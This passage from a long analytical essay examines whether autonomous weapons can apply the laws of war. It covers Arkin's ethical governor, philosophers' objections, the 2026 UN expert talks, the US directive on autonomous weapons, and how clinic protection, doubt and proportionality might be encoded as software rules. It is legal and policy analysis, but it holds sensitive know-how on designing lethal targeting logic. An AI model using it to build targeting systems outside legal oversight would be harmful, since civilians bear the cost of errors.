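Arkin, the roboticist behind the ethical governor, thinks software could apply the laws of war in narrow settings, perhaps better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge. A machine has no life to protect, so it can wait for a clearer picture where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants. He argues that the fair comparison is with real soldiers, without claiming that machines would be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium until machines pass that test.

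Comparing the error rates of autonomous weapons and soldiers is fair but difficult. A soldier's mistakes are mostly his own, whereas a fault in a classifier is present in every copy of the weapon, so a whole fleet may make the same mistake at once. A lower average error rate also doesn't establish that a commander acted lawfully, because that depends on the particular attack and what he could feasibly have checked. And the soldiers' error rate comes from years of patrols in crowded towns, so it isn't directly comparable with the error rate of a weapon tested against tanks in a desert.

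Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law and former US Air Force lawyer, argues that the lawfulness of using a weapon depends on the setting. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is unlawful in a city, but there may be nothing wrong with using it against warships far out at sea or in a tank battle where there are no civilians. He argues that people can also make some of the value judgments beforehand, for instance by fixing how much incidental harm the weapon may risk for each type of target. On his account, the machine only compares an estimate of that harm with the limit a person has set.

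This is how the forty-minute example works, and the argument is sound as long as the setting stays as the commander pictured it. It applies better to civilians than to enemy soldiers, who can surrender or be wounded anywhere. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an American reconnaissance drone. People were watching the drone's pictures, so its software did not need to recognise the surrender.

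### Can a commander delegate the judgement?

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro objected in principle to machines applying the law. He compared a decision to kill in war to a legal proceeding, in which someone must weigh evidence, interpret a rule written for other cases, and answer for the result. On Asaro's view, even if a program's output matches what a conscientious judge would have decided, nobody has judged the case.

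Commanders delegate all the time, though. A colonel lets a sergeant decide whether to fire, and a gunner relies on a fuze to time the shell's burst. Asaro can answer that the sergeant has legal duties of his own, so a person bound by the law still makes the decision. The fuze makes no legal decision because the gunner has already judged the target. An autonomous weapon is like the fuze when it checks whether a tank is inside a boundary. But when it classifies two men as "surrendering" or "not surrendering" and strikes on the result, it makes a decision like the sergeant's, which the law assigns to a person, and no person has considered the question.

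Asaro's argument is strong against a weapon that must answer a legal question itself, and better accuracy wouldn't remove the objection. It has little force against a weapon whose commander answered every legal question before launch, based on facts that will still hold when the weapon strikes. Some philosophers go further and hold that a machine should never kill a person, however good the planning.

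Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and long-standing campaigner against these weapons, put more weight on what machines can't do. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no positive feature to look for, and a civilian's protection can depend on intent. Part of this case is weaker now that AI models can describe a scene in detail and produce a passable argument about Article 41, which no system could do when Sharkey was writing in the early 2010s. The part about intent holds up better, since a sharper image of a man carrying a rifle still does not show why he is carrying it. But anyone who rests the whole case on what machines can't do has to be ready to give it up if machines gain those abilities, a risk that Asaro's argument avoids.

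### The ICRC's two limits

The ICRC wants states to settle by treaty part of the division between what software may apply and what people must judge. Its August 2026 working paper proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. States could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC presents both rules as additions to existing IHL, so an engineer who builds them in today is following a policy or a moral view and should label the rules that way.

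The ICRC's case against weapons that target people is mainly about risk. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not be likely to hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears breaches of the old ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire them too.

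A defender of Schmitt's position could argue that nothing is wrong with using a machine to stop an infantry assault across empty ground, since artillery would kill the same soldiers with less precision. The usual answer is that within minutes some of the attackers are wounded and others want to surrender, and the weapon has to tell them apart from those still fighting. A commander might limit the weapon to the first minutes, but that works only if he stops it in time, and a treaty rule also has to work when commanders are careless.

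The restriction to military objectives by nature is based on how long an object's status lasts. A tank remains a military objective, while the bus in the ICRC's example stops being one when the soldiers get off. The restriction would favour insurgents, who often fight from pick-up trucks, which become military objectives only through use. A weapon under this rule could attack a regular army's tanks but not those trucks. The ICRC's supporters can reply that a soldier may still attack a pick-up after a person has looked at it. The rule also leaves the two men beside their tank unprotected, since the target profile matched the vehicle. It makes mistakes about the type of object rarer but does not address surrender or a clinic next door, so the commander's limits remain necessary.

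### What the governmental experts agreed

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their report by consensus. The December draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The agreed phrase is "control and human judgment", and delegates cared a good deal about the new word order. Israel and Britain supported it. Israel thought the old phrase could be read as implying continuous human control of the weapon. Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms are one of several kinds of control, while the judgement that applies the law must stay human. That is close to the division in the forty-minute example, where the boundary and the timer provide the control. In its statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both words. Bangladesh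 worried that human involvement could become merely remote or procedural.

The ICRC told the meeting that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

The December draft asked states to ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. The wording under discussion in the last week let people control a weapon directly or indirectly, provided they determined that its use would comply with the law. Bangladesh wanted a determination about the particular attack, because a general finding that the weapon is lawful would not be enough. New Zealand feared that the compliance requirement might apply only to the determination and not to the weapon's conduct. In the transcript of the United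 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later summarised the result as requiring control and human judgement and specifying how people exercise them.

The adopted text has no reference to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The December draft included a call for "due regard for ethical considerations", and as late as 1 September Human Rights Watch was praising a paragraph under which a human would assess them alongside the law. A reviewer therefore cannot cite the adopted text when asking a ministry to show that anyone considered the ethics of a weapon.

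Other deletions matter more directly to engineers. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The deletions included references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The restriction to military objects had been removed earlier. The chair's suggested wording had also left the number of engagements out of the limits, and the ICRC was asking for it to be put back.

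Human Rights Watch says the legal standard was narrowed from international law in general to IHL alone. In his summary, however, the chair called it "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can also include human rights law and criminal law. If his summary follows the text, the narrowing is probably smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests.

The report does not bind anyone yet. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase about control and judgement sets no new legal standard, and that each "must" in the report refers only to duties a state already has. Canada held that the practical limits depend on context and are not cumulative obligations, while the ICRC held that they are a minimum and that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary. An engineer can use the report as a checklist with unusually broad support, but should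 label a line "law" only if the same rule exists in a treaty or customary law.

### Two years to develop an instrument

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which these talks take place, met to decide what to do with the report at a conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

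After hours of work on the verb in the new mandate, the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. This still goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked the group only to formulate "elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The News' *'Killer robots'* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of the three can block a protocol. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

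Frustration with that veto may move the talks elsewhere. In October, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument at a UN General Assembly committee, which can act by majority vote. A treaty made without the main producers would bind only the states that joined it. But the convention banning anti-personnel mines, which also began outside the consensus system, has influenced some states that never signed it.

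### The American directive

American forces work under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, a deliberately flexible standard. The right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon, according to an American government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer. Judgement here means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to approve each strike.

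The 2023 text also sets some firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as guns that defend a crewed ship under an operator's supervision.

President Trump's June memorandum set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. In July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for no more than an update of the definitions. Until it is clear which version is in force, a label reading "required by Directive 3000.09" needs the version's date, because a requirement from 2023 may no longer exist.

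Reports that American joint doctrine has also changed deserve more caution. In June the Russian site Life.ru described new principles under which AI could initiate action while a person observes, and quoted a passage saying that the speed of future combat might require fully autonomous systems. It also reported a Pentagon official's assurance that current technology does not select and strike targets by itself. Taken literally, that assurance is hard to reconcile with ship-defence guns, which do this in automatic mode. A translated extract in a news story is not enough to establish whether the passage permits fully autonomous systems or only predicts a need for them, and a programmer would need to know which.

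The Pentagon is building a command that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, about a year before the Geneva group's mandate ends.

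## Writing the law's prohibitions and duties as constraints

Once a ministry has decided which legal questions people will answer, an engineer has to write the remaining rules as conditions that software can test. The natural rules to start with are the prohibitions on attacking civilians, medical units and people hors de combat, and the duty to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. They resemble the rules programmers are used to, because applying them doesn't require weighing military advantage against civilian lives. But most have exceptions, and all contain terms that no sensor can measure.

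### Translating one article

Suppose there is a clinic in a farmhouse in Area North, with a red cross painted on the roof. Article 12 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on medical units, and Article 13 sets out when a civilian one loses that protection. An engineer could translate Article 13 in four steps:

1. Name the action. Here it is an attack on *x*, where *x* is whatever the weapon proposes to hit.
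2. Write the general rule. If *x* is a medical unit, do not attack *x*.
3. Add the exception. The rule gives way if people use *x* to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function, and ignore a warning that gave them, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply.
4. Add the limits on the exception. It is not a harmful act for the staff to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, to post sentries, to keep rifles they have just taken from the wounded, or to treat soldiers.

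Writing this down is quick. Deciding whether the terms apply to a particular farmhouse is much harder.

| Term in the condition | What software might detect or look up | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical unit | A red cross; an entry on a list of places not to strike | Whether the place is organised for medical purposes and a party to the conflict has authorised it |
| Acts harmful to the enemy | Gunfire from a window | Whether the people firing are attacking or defending patients |
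| Outside its humanitarian function | Trucks arriving at night | Whether they bring ammunition or bandages |
| Reasonable time | Minutes since the warning | Whether the staff could have moved their patients by then |
| Ignored the warning | Whether the gunfire continues | Whether a pause means that the misuse has ended |

The requirements in the first row appear in a paper on medical care in war by Chatham House, a London policy institute (2026). A clinic that fails them is still a civilian object, and Chatham House points out that the general rules of IHL protect all civilian healthcare facilities and ambulances. So if the software finds that *x* is not a medical unit, it must still apply the ordinary rule for civilian objects and must not treat the finding as permission to fire.

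"Acts harmful to the enemy" is the most difficult term to encode. *The notion of "acts harmful to the enemy" under international humanitarian law* (2020) calls it "largely uncharted" and explains it partly in terms of good faith and hostile purposes, which a camera cannot record. According to the ICRC (2019), no treaty rule explicitly states when individual medical personnel lose their protection, so lawyers borrow the rules for medical units.

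Lawyers have analysed "direct participation in hostilities", the exception to the ban on attacking civilians, in more detail. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes it as an individual's specific involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of war. Under guidance that Nils Melzer wrote for the ICRC in 2009, the act must be likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, must cause that harm directly, and must be designed to support one side against the other. Driving ammunition to a firing position therefore counts as direct participation, but driving it from the factory to a port does not. An engineer who adopts this guidance has three legal requirements to encode instead of one term, and an image of a truck full of crates is not enough to determine whether any of them is met.

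### The logic of duty and permission

Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Georg Henrik von Wright started its modern form in 1951. In the standard version, O(*a*), "*a* is obligatory", is true when *a* holds in every ideal situation, meaning every situation in which everyone does what they ought to do. Two principles follow:

- If O(*a* → *b*) and O(*a*), then O(*b*). Duties carry over to whatever they imply.
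- O(*a*) and O(not-*a*) are never both true. Duties do not conflict.

The second principle poses no problem for bans on attacking. A weapon that holds fire complies with all of them at once, so engineers can add any number of bans without creating a contradiction. Duties to act are harder, especially those that arise only after something has gone wrong, such as the duty to collect and care for the wounded.

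The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic mishandles such duties. Suppose the unit shells the clinic by mistake. Let *h* mean "the unit hits the clinic" and *s* mean "the unit's medics leave their post to help there". These four statements all seem reasonable:

1. O(not-*h*): the unit ought not to hit the clinic.
2. O(not-*h* → not-*s*): it ought to be that, if the unit does not hit the clinic, the medics stay at their post.
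3. *h* → O(*s*): if the unit hits the clinic, the medics ought to go there.
4. *h*: the unit hits the clinic.

Statements 1 and 2 yield O(not-*s*), while 3 and 4 yield O(*s*). The medics must both stay and go, which the logic rules out. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive a permission to shell the clinic again. Many of the repairs logicians have proposed tie each duty to the circumstances in which it applies. An engineer should do the same by storing "care for the wounded" as a duty that begins when there are wounded.

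### When one rule defeats another

Exceptions require a different change to the logic. In classical logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion. Legal reasoning does not work like that, since a lawyer who concludes that a clinic is protected will withdraw the conclusion on learning that there is a mortar in the yard. In defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, a rule's conclusion stands unless a stronger rule that also applies defeats it. The programmer writes the rules and states which beats which. For the clinic, they might be:

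- R1: If *x* is a medical unit, *x* has special protection.
- R2: If people at *x* commit harmful acts and ignore a warning, *x* loses special protection. R2 beats R1.
- R3: If gunfire comes from *x*, people at *x* are committing harmful acts.
- R4: If the people firing are guards defending patients with light weapons, they are not committing harmful acts. R4 beats R3.

At 10:00 the software has only the fact that *x* is a clinic, so R1 protects it. At 10:05 someone fires from the yard. R3 now applies, but R2 does not because nobody has given a warning, so the clinic keeps its protection. The unit warns the clinic, the firing continues past the time limit, and R2 defeats R1. Then an officer learns that the shots come from guards driving off looters. R4 defeats R3, so R2 no longer applies and R1 protects the clinic again, without any change to the rules.

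Even while R2 applied, it did not by itself make an attack on the clinic lawful. Jourdan (2026), in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, distinguishes committing acts harmful to the enemy from meeting the test for a military objective. If the clinic's ambulance carried ammunition yesterday but is empty today, destroying it would bring no definite military advantage. The engineer therefore needs another rule, which R2 cannot defeat, forbidding attacks on anything that is not a military objective. If a programmer encodes "loses special protection" as "may be attacked", the software will repeat that legal mistake every time it applies the rule.

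Programmers have built tax and benefits software on similar principles. Catala, a programming language for statutes, lets them write a general rule and then its exceptions, in the order the statute sets them out. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that a Catala version of the French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from another program. That check was possible because the simulator gave an official answer for each family, but no such simulator exists for Article 13.

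It also helps if lawyers can read the code. In a user study for *Catala* (2021), researchers asked participants whether they could certify that a piece of code did "exactly what the law says and nothing more". The researchers believed that lawyers could become confident enough to do so if they knew the law in question and had basic training in Catala. A legal adviser who signs off a weapon's constraints would need at least that much knowledge and training.

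### What the software does when it does not know

Many rule-based programs treat whatever they cannot prove as false. This default is safe for R2, because the clinic stays protected if the software has no record of a warning. It is dangerous for the rule "if a soldier is wounded, do not attack him". If the software cannot prove that a soldier is wounded, it treats him as fit and does not apply the prohibition. An engineer should give such facts three possible values (true, false and unknown) and decide for each rule what the software does when the value is unknown.

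Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. Neither article states how much doubt is needed for the presumption to apply. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumptions apply only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that they do not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. A programmer encoding these presumptions has to choose a numerical threshold for doubt.

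A classifier's confidence score is not that number either. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in the valley are fighters, and a classifier recognises 95% of fighters but mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. It will label about 48 fighters (0.95 × 50) and about 48 civilians (0.05 × 950) as fighters. Half the people it calls fighters are therefore civilians, even though it classifies 95% of people correctly. How much doubt remains about a particular person depends on the proportion of fighters in the valley, which the commander is more likely to know than the manufacturer.

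Article 41 has no presumption of this kind. It protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. The engineer must therefore decide what a weapon should recognise, and whether to judge that by its own sensors or by what a soldier in the same place would have seen. The rule can hardly mean the weapon's own sensors, because an army could then reduce its obligations by fitting worse sensors.

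### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, turned rules like these into a working program. The US Army Research Office funded the work. The program, called an ethical governor, is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe speeds. When the program blocks a lethal action, it substitutes a non-lethal one, which may be to continue the mission.

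Each constraint is a record that both people and software can read. One published example contains the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

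The full format also has a classification field, which the governor uses to decide which constraints to apply first. The type is either prohibition or obligation. Constraints from the laws of war go into a long-term memory that can be changed only with two people's permission, and constraints from a mission's ROE go into a short-term memory. The software uses the type, the activity flag and the logical form. An operator can use the origin and the descriptions to understand why the governor allowed or blocked a strike.

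The check runs in this order:

1. A person must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military necessity.
2. The target must be "sufficiently discriminated". The perception software supplies a label, such as "combatant", with a degree of certainty λ, which must reach a threshold τ that people set before the mission.
3. Every active prohibition must be false. If any is true, the governor blocks the strike and reports which one. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
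4. At least one active obligation must be true. If none is, the weapon holds fire and continues its mission.
5. A proportionality step then looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm acceptable, and blocks the strike if there are none.

If *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the prohibitions and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ the obligations, steps 3 and 4 amount to

not-(*f*₁ or … or *f*ₘ) and (*o*₁ or … or *o*ₙ).

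A single prohibition is enough to stop a strike. Step 4 requires only one obligation, but if someone forgets to load any obligations, the weapon never fires.

In standard deontic logic, duties never conflict, so requiring an act to be both obligatory and not forbidden would be redundant. The governor needs both tests because its separate lists of obligations and prohibitions may well conflict. If the ROE require attacks on convoys and a convoy stops beside a monument, the prohibition overrides the obligation to attack. This is a simple kind of defeasible reasoning with one fixed priority. The prototype does not rank the prohibitions against each other, so a programmer has to write any exception into the logical form of the rule it limits.

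The obligation test prevents a weapon from firing merely because nothing forbids it, but it also blocks permitted strikes that no rule requires. Neither IHL nor the unit's card requires anyone to strike the truck in the valley, so neither would satisfy step 4. To make the weapon usable, someone would have to rewrite the card's "may" as an order to engage, and the commander would lose his discretion. A better design might count a specific instruction from the commander as the obligation.

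The published constraints are also not exact translations of the law. The cultural property record is labelled "laws of war", but its logical form forbids attacks on any target *near* a landmark, whereas the law protects the landmark itself. The rule on civilian hospitals follows Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which they may "in no circumstances" be attacked, but leaves out Article 19's exception for acts harmful to the enemy. Both departures make the weapon more cautious, which is the right way for a prototype to err, but a reviewer who read only the label and the description would not notice them.

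### Two simulated missions

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. A simulated drone flew a fixed route and could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two designated zones. The researchers set the underlying software to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The evidence module records that the target has been identified, is inside a zone, and is close to a cultural landmark. This makes the cultural property constraint true, so the governor blocks the strike.

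In the other case, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition blocks an attack on the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true. The proportionality step finds a weapon release position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the strike.

Both runs came out as the designers intended, which shows that a program can apply written constraints to a list of facts and report which constraint stopped it. The facts came from a simulated world, and the paper calls accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research". Nobody tested what the governor does when the perception software mistakes the hospital for a barracks. Neither scenario includes a surrendering soldier, although the algorithm has a branch for one. Two demonstrations without error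 rates are not evidence that such a weapon would obey the law more often than soldiers do.

Arkin's theory also requires more of the constraints than these runs could test. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of slides on Arkin's book, quotes a definition under which the constraints must "span" the laws of war and ROE across every situation the robot might discern. The slides also describe an "ethical adapter", which adds up a "guilt" score for outcomes such as civilian deaths and forbids all lethal action once the score passes a maximum. The adapter would limit the damage from a missing constraint only after people had died.

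### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers may encode the same law differently even when the facts are certain. Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the military academy at West Point, with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, tested this with a simple law by asking 52 programmers, working separately, to automate enforcement of a speed limit. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each program had to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

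Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point. They had two weeks and were given the speed limits along the route. In one of the three conditions, they had to implement "the letter of the law". In another, the researchers gave a spoken briefing on a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

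The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much of the difficulty was in deciding what counts as one offence. If the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver speeds for ten minutes, one program issues 600 tickets and another issues one. The students also had to decide whether to allow a margin, as police officers usually do. The car exceeded the limit on hilly stretches even with its cruise control set correctly. Some students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

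The experiment did not test IHL, and the students had no legal training. Lawyers working with experienced engineers would probably agree more often. The researchers recommended a specification and rigorous testing. A disagreement over how many tickets to issue is also less serious than one over whether the driver was speeding.

But the counting problem has a close parallel in Article 51, under which a civilian loses protection "for such time as" he takes a direct part in hostilities. If a man fires, puts down his rifle to eat, and picks it up again an hour later, one programmer will code a single period of participation and another will code two, with an hour of protection between them. Even with clean data, they would disagree about whether the weapon may kill him during that hour.

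The students' overzealous programs suggest another difficulty. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that lawmakers wrote many laws on the assumption that people would enforce them with some leniency. The ban on shooting prisoners does not rely on leniency, and a machine that never broke it would be an improvement. But the law also permits soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, and they often choose not to. George Orwell wrote that in Spain he held his fire at a fascist soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks every target the law allows could kill many people whom soldiers would have spared.

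More recent work compares encodings automatically. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes how Vernie and Grabmair used a SAT solver to find cases on which language models' encodings of EU law disagree. A SAT solver is a program that searches for combinations of facts that make a logical formula true. The paper also reports that different deputies win seats on Italy's 2022 results under competing readings of the country's electoral law. A ministry could have two teams encode Article 13 separately, then use a solver to look for a clinic that one version protects and the other does not. Its lawyers would then debate that case before anyone deployed the weapon. The method cannot reveal a mistake that both teams made.

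### Open texture

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legal terms have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to some cases but unclearly to others that nobody foresaw. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. On this view, an engineer could not write down the full meaning of "acts harmful to the enemy", however carefully they drafted it, because some of that meaning is settled only when a new case arises.

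Schieman points to a rule in Article 57 that requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The rule could restrict an attacker severely or barely at all, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets.

Context can also change whether a rule applies, even when its terms seem clear. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would keep out a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives an example closer to autonomous weapons, a decommissioned tank in a playground for children to climb on. A classifier would be right to label it a tank, but attacking it would be a catastrophe. Sparrow also notes that in some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that an unconscious soldier may look much like one lying in ambush. People usually resolve such cases using background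 knowledge, such as why a tank would be in a playground.

Engineers could leave the open terms uncoded and refer them to a person. Sparrow objects that a machine has to understand a moral problem to recognise that it is difficult, so if we can't trust its judgement, we can't trust it to refer the right cases. This objection also applies to legal problems, and it is strong against a weapon that refers only the cases it classifies as doubtful. It is weaker against crude triggers that don't require the weapon to recognise difficulty, such as "ask before firing at anything within 300 metres of a red cross" or "ask before firing at any vehicle that has stopped". These triggers will send many easy cases to the operator and miss any difficulty that has no visible sign.

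A language model could offer an opinion on whether gunfire from a clinic is a harmful act, which the 2009 prototype could not do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) derives measures from IHL's targeting norms to assess how language models choose targets. Such tests can show that a model breaks clear rules, but they are much weaker evidence of how it applies open terms, because nobody can mark an answer right or wrong when lawyers disagree about it.

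### Keeping to the clear cases

Sparrow himself accepts the best reply to the objection from context, which Schmitt also relies on, that the weapon should be used only where the terms are clear. He thinks existing systems can reliably distinguish military from civilian objects in settings such as air-to-air combat or attacks on air defences, so he rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

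Restricting the setting adds the premise that, within this area and period, everything that fits the target profile is a military objective. The weapon then needs only to test whether an object fits the profile. The term "military objective" is still open-textured, but a person has already applied it to everything the weapon is likely to encounter. The constraint record should include this premise, the name of the officer who vouched for it and the time it expires, because all the weapon's later conclusions depend on it. If a museum moves an old tank onto the road, for example, the premise becomes false and the software will not detect the error.

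The premise leaves out people who are hors de combat. In Sparrow's example, a warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew at the pumps, may have the same radar signature as one still fighting. He considers "surrender beacons", transmitters that would signal that a crew had stopped fighting, and thinks they are more practical for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers. A beacon would let sensors detect surrender, but it would not help a crew whose transmitter had been destroyed along with its guns.

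## Representing proportionality and precautions

Proportionality can be hard to apply even when nobody disputes the facts, whereas the rule on clinics is hard to apply because the facts are hard to establish. Two commanders may agree on what a strike would destroy and how many civilians it would probably kill, and still disagree about whether that is too many. An engineer who encodes proportionality has to compare expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, though the two share no unit.

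### The treaty test, term by term

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An engineer encoding this rule must decide how to represent each term.

The proportionality rule compares *expected* civilian harm with *anticipated* military advantage, so both sides of the comparison are forecasts. In the Galić case of 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers call this person the reasonable commander. A reviewer therefore needs to see the estimate as it stood before the strike.

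*Incidental harm* covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count. Whether damage to a building counts can depend on the building's legal classification. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures*, soldiers who happen to be inside a shop do not make it a military objective, so damage to the shop is incidental harm. If they use it to store weapons or to snipe from, it may become a military objective, and many lawyers would then leave the damage to the building out of the estimate. Lawyers also disagree about how far the estimate should include indirect effects, such as water pumps stopping after a power station is bombed. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin (2025), in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, list "reverberating effects" and "cumulative harm" among their proposed legal reforms.

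*Concrete and direct military advantage* excludes political or remote gains. An ICRC expert meeting spent one session on defining these words and part of another on whether the attacker may count the safety of its own troops. Geiss describes considerable controversy over the second question in *The Principle of Proportionality*. Some design documents replace the treaty's comparison of expected civilian harm with military advantage altogether. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes weighing detected threats against the risks of countermeasures. Software built to that description would apply a different test from the treaty's, because destroying an empty bridge may bring a large military advantage even though the bridge threatens nobody.

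Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so a program cannot decide whether harm is *excessive* by checking whether it is greater than the advantage. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, but the Rome Statute makes such an attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. A weapon programmed with the Rome Statute's test could therefore violate the Protocol even if no one commits a crime under the Statute.

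Even the term *attack* is ambiguous. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates the usual position that each attack must satisfy proportionality. If a weapon may strike three times, an engineer has to know whether the strikes are one attack or three. Britain and several other states have declared that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. If the whole deployment counts as one attack, the value of the first two strikes could hide that the third achieves nothing.

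### A numerical threshold

One way to encode the proportionality rule is to score the military advantage and allow a certain number of expected civilian deaths per point. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is parked beside a farmhouse (all numbers here are invented). The staff score the advantage of destroying it (*A*) at 6 out of 10 and allow half an expected death per point (*k*), which gives a limit of 3. They believe there are eight people in the house (*n*) and that each has a 30% chance of being killed (*p*). The weapon may strike only if *n* × *p* ≤ *k* × *A*.

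| Situation | Expected deaths | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Permitted |
| Four neighbours are visiting | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Forbidden |
| The launcher is nearly out of rockets, so the staff score it at 4 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Forbidden |
| The legal adviser prefers 0.35 deaths per point | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 | Forbidden |

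Any rule that draws a line has cases close to it, so the fact that small changes reverse the result is not in itself an objection. But a commander who saw how close this case was would probably wait or look again, whereas the formula returns the same "permitted" at 2.9 expected deaths as at 0.1. An engineer can partly correct this by entering ranges. If the house could hold 5 to 15 people, the expected deaths run from 1.5 to 4.5, and the software should refer the case to a person because the limit lies inside that range.

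The average also does not show how the risk is distributed. An estimate of 2.4 deaths could mean that two or three people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 30% chance that the house will collapse and kill all eight. The treaty gives no guidance on which is worse.

Better data would improve *n* and *p*, but *A* and *k* are not measurements. The staff can perhaps rank targets by importance, but multiplying the score assumes that a 6 is worth exactly twice a 3. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says of *k*: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient."

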